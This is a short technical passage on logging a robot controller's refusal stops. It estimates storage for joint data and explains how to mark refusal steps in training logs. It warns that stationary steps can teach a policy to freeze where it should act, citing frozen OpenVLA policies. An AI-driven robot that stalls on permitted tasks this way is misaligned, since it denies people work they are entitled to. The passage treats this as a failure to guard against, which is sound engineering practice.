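Storage is manageable. Six joints with four channels each, at four bytes per value and 500 samples a second, produce 48 kB a second, or about 170 MB an hour. The controller can hold the most recent data in memory and save only the ten seconds around each stop, which is 480 kB. At the earlier estimate of 8,000 refusals a year, that is less than 4 GB a year.

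In training data, the mark should also appear as a column in the joint log, with a value at every step of the refusal. A filter could then remove idle steps but keep the marked ones. Stationary steps can teach a policy to stop where it should act, as with the frozen OpenVLA policies. Developers who keep refusals would therefore need to pair each one with the instruction that caused it, include enough ordinary demonstrations from similar poses, and test whether the policy still starts its permitted tasks.
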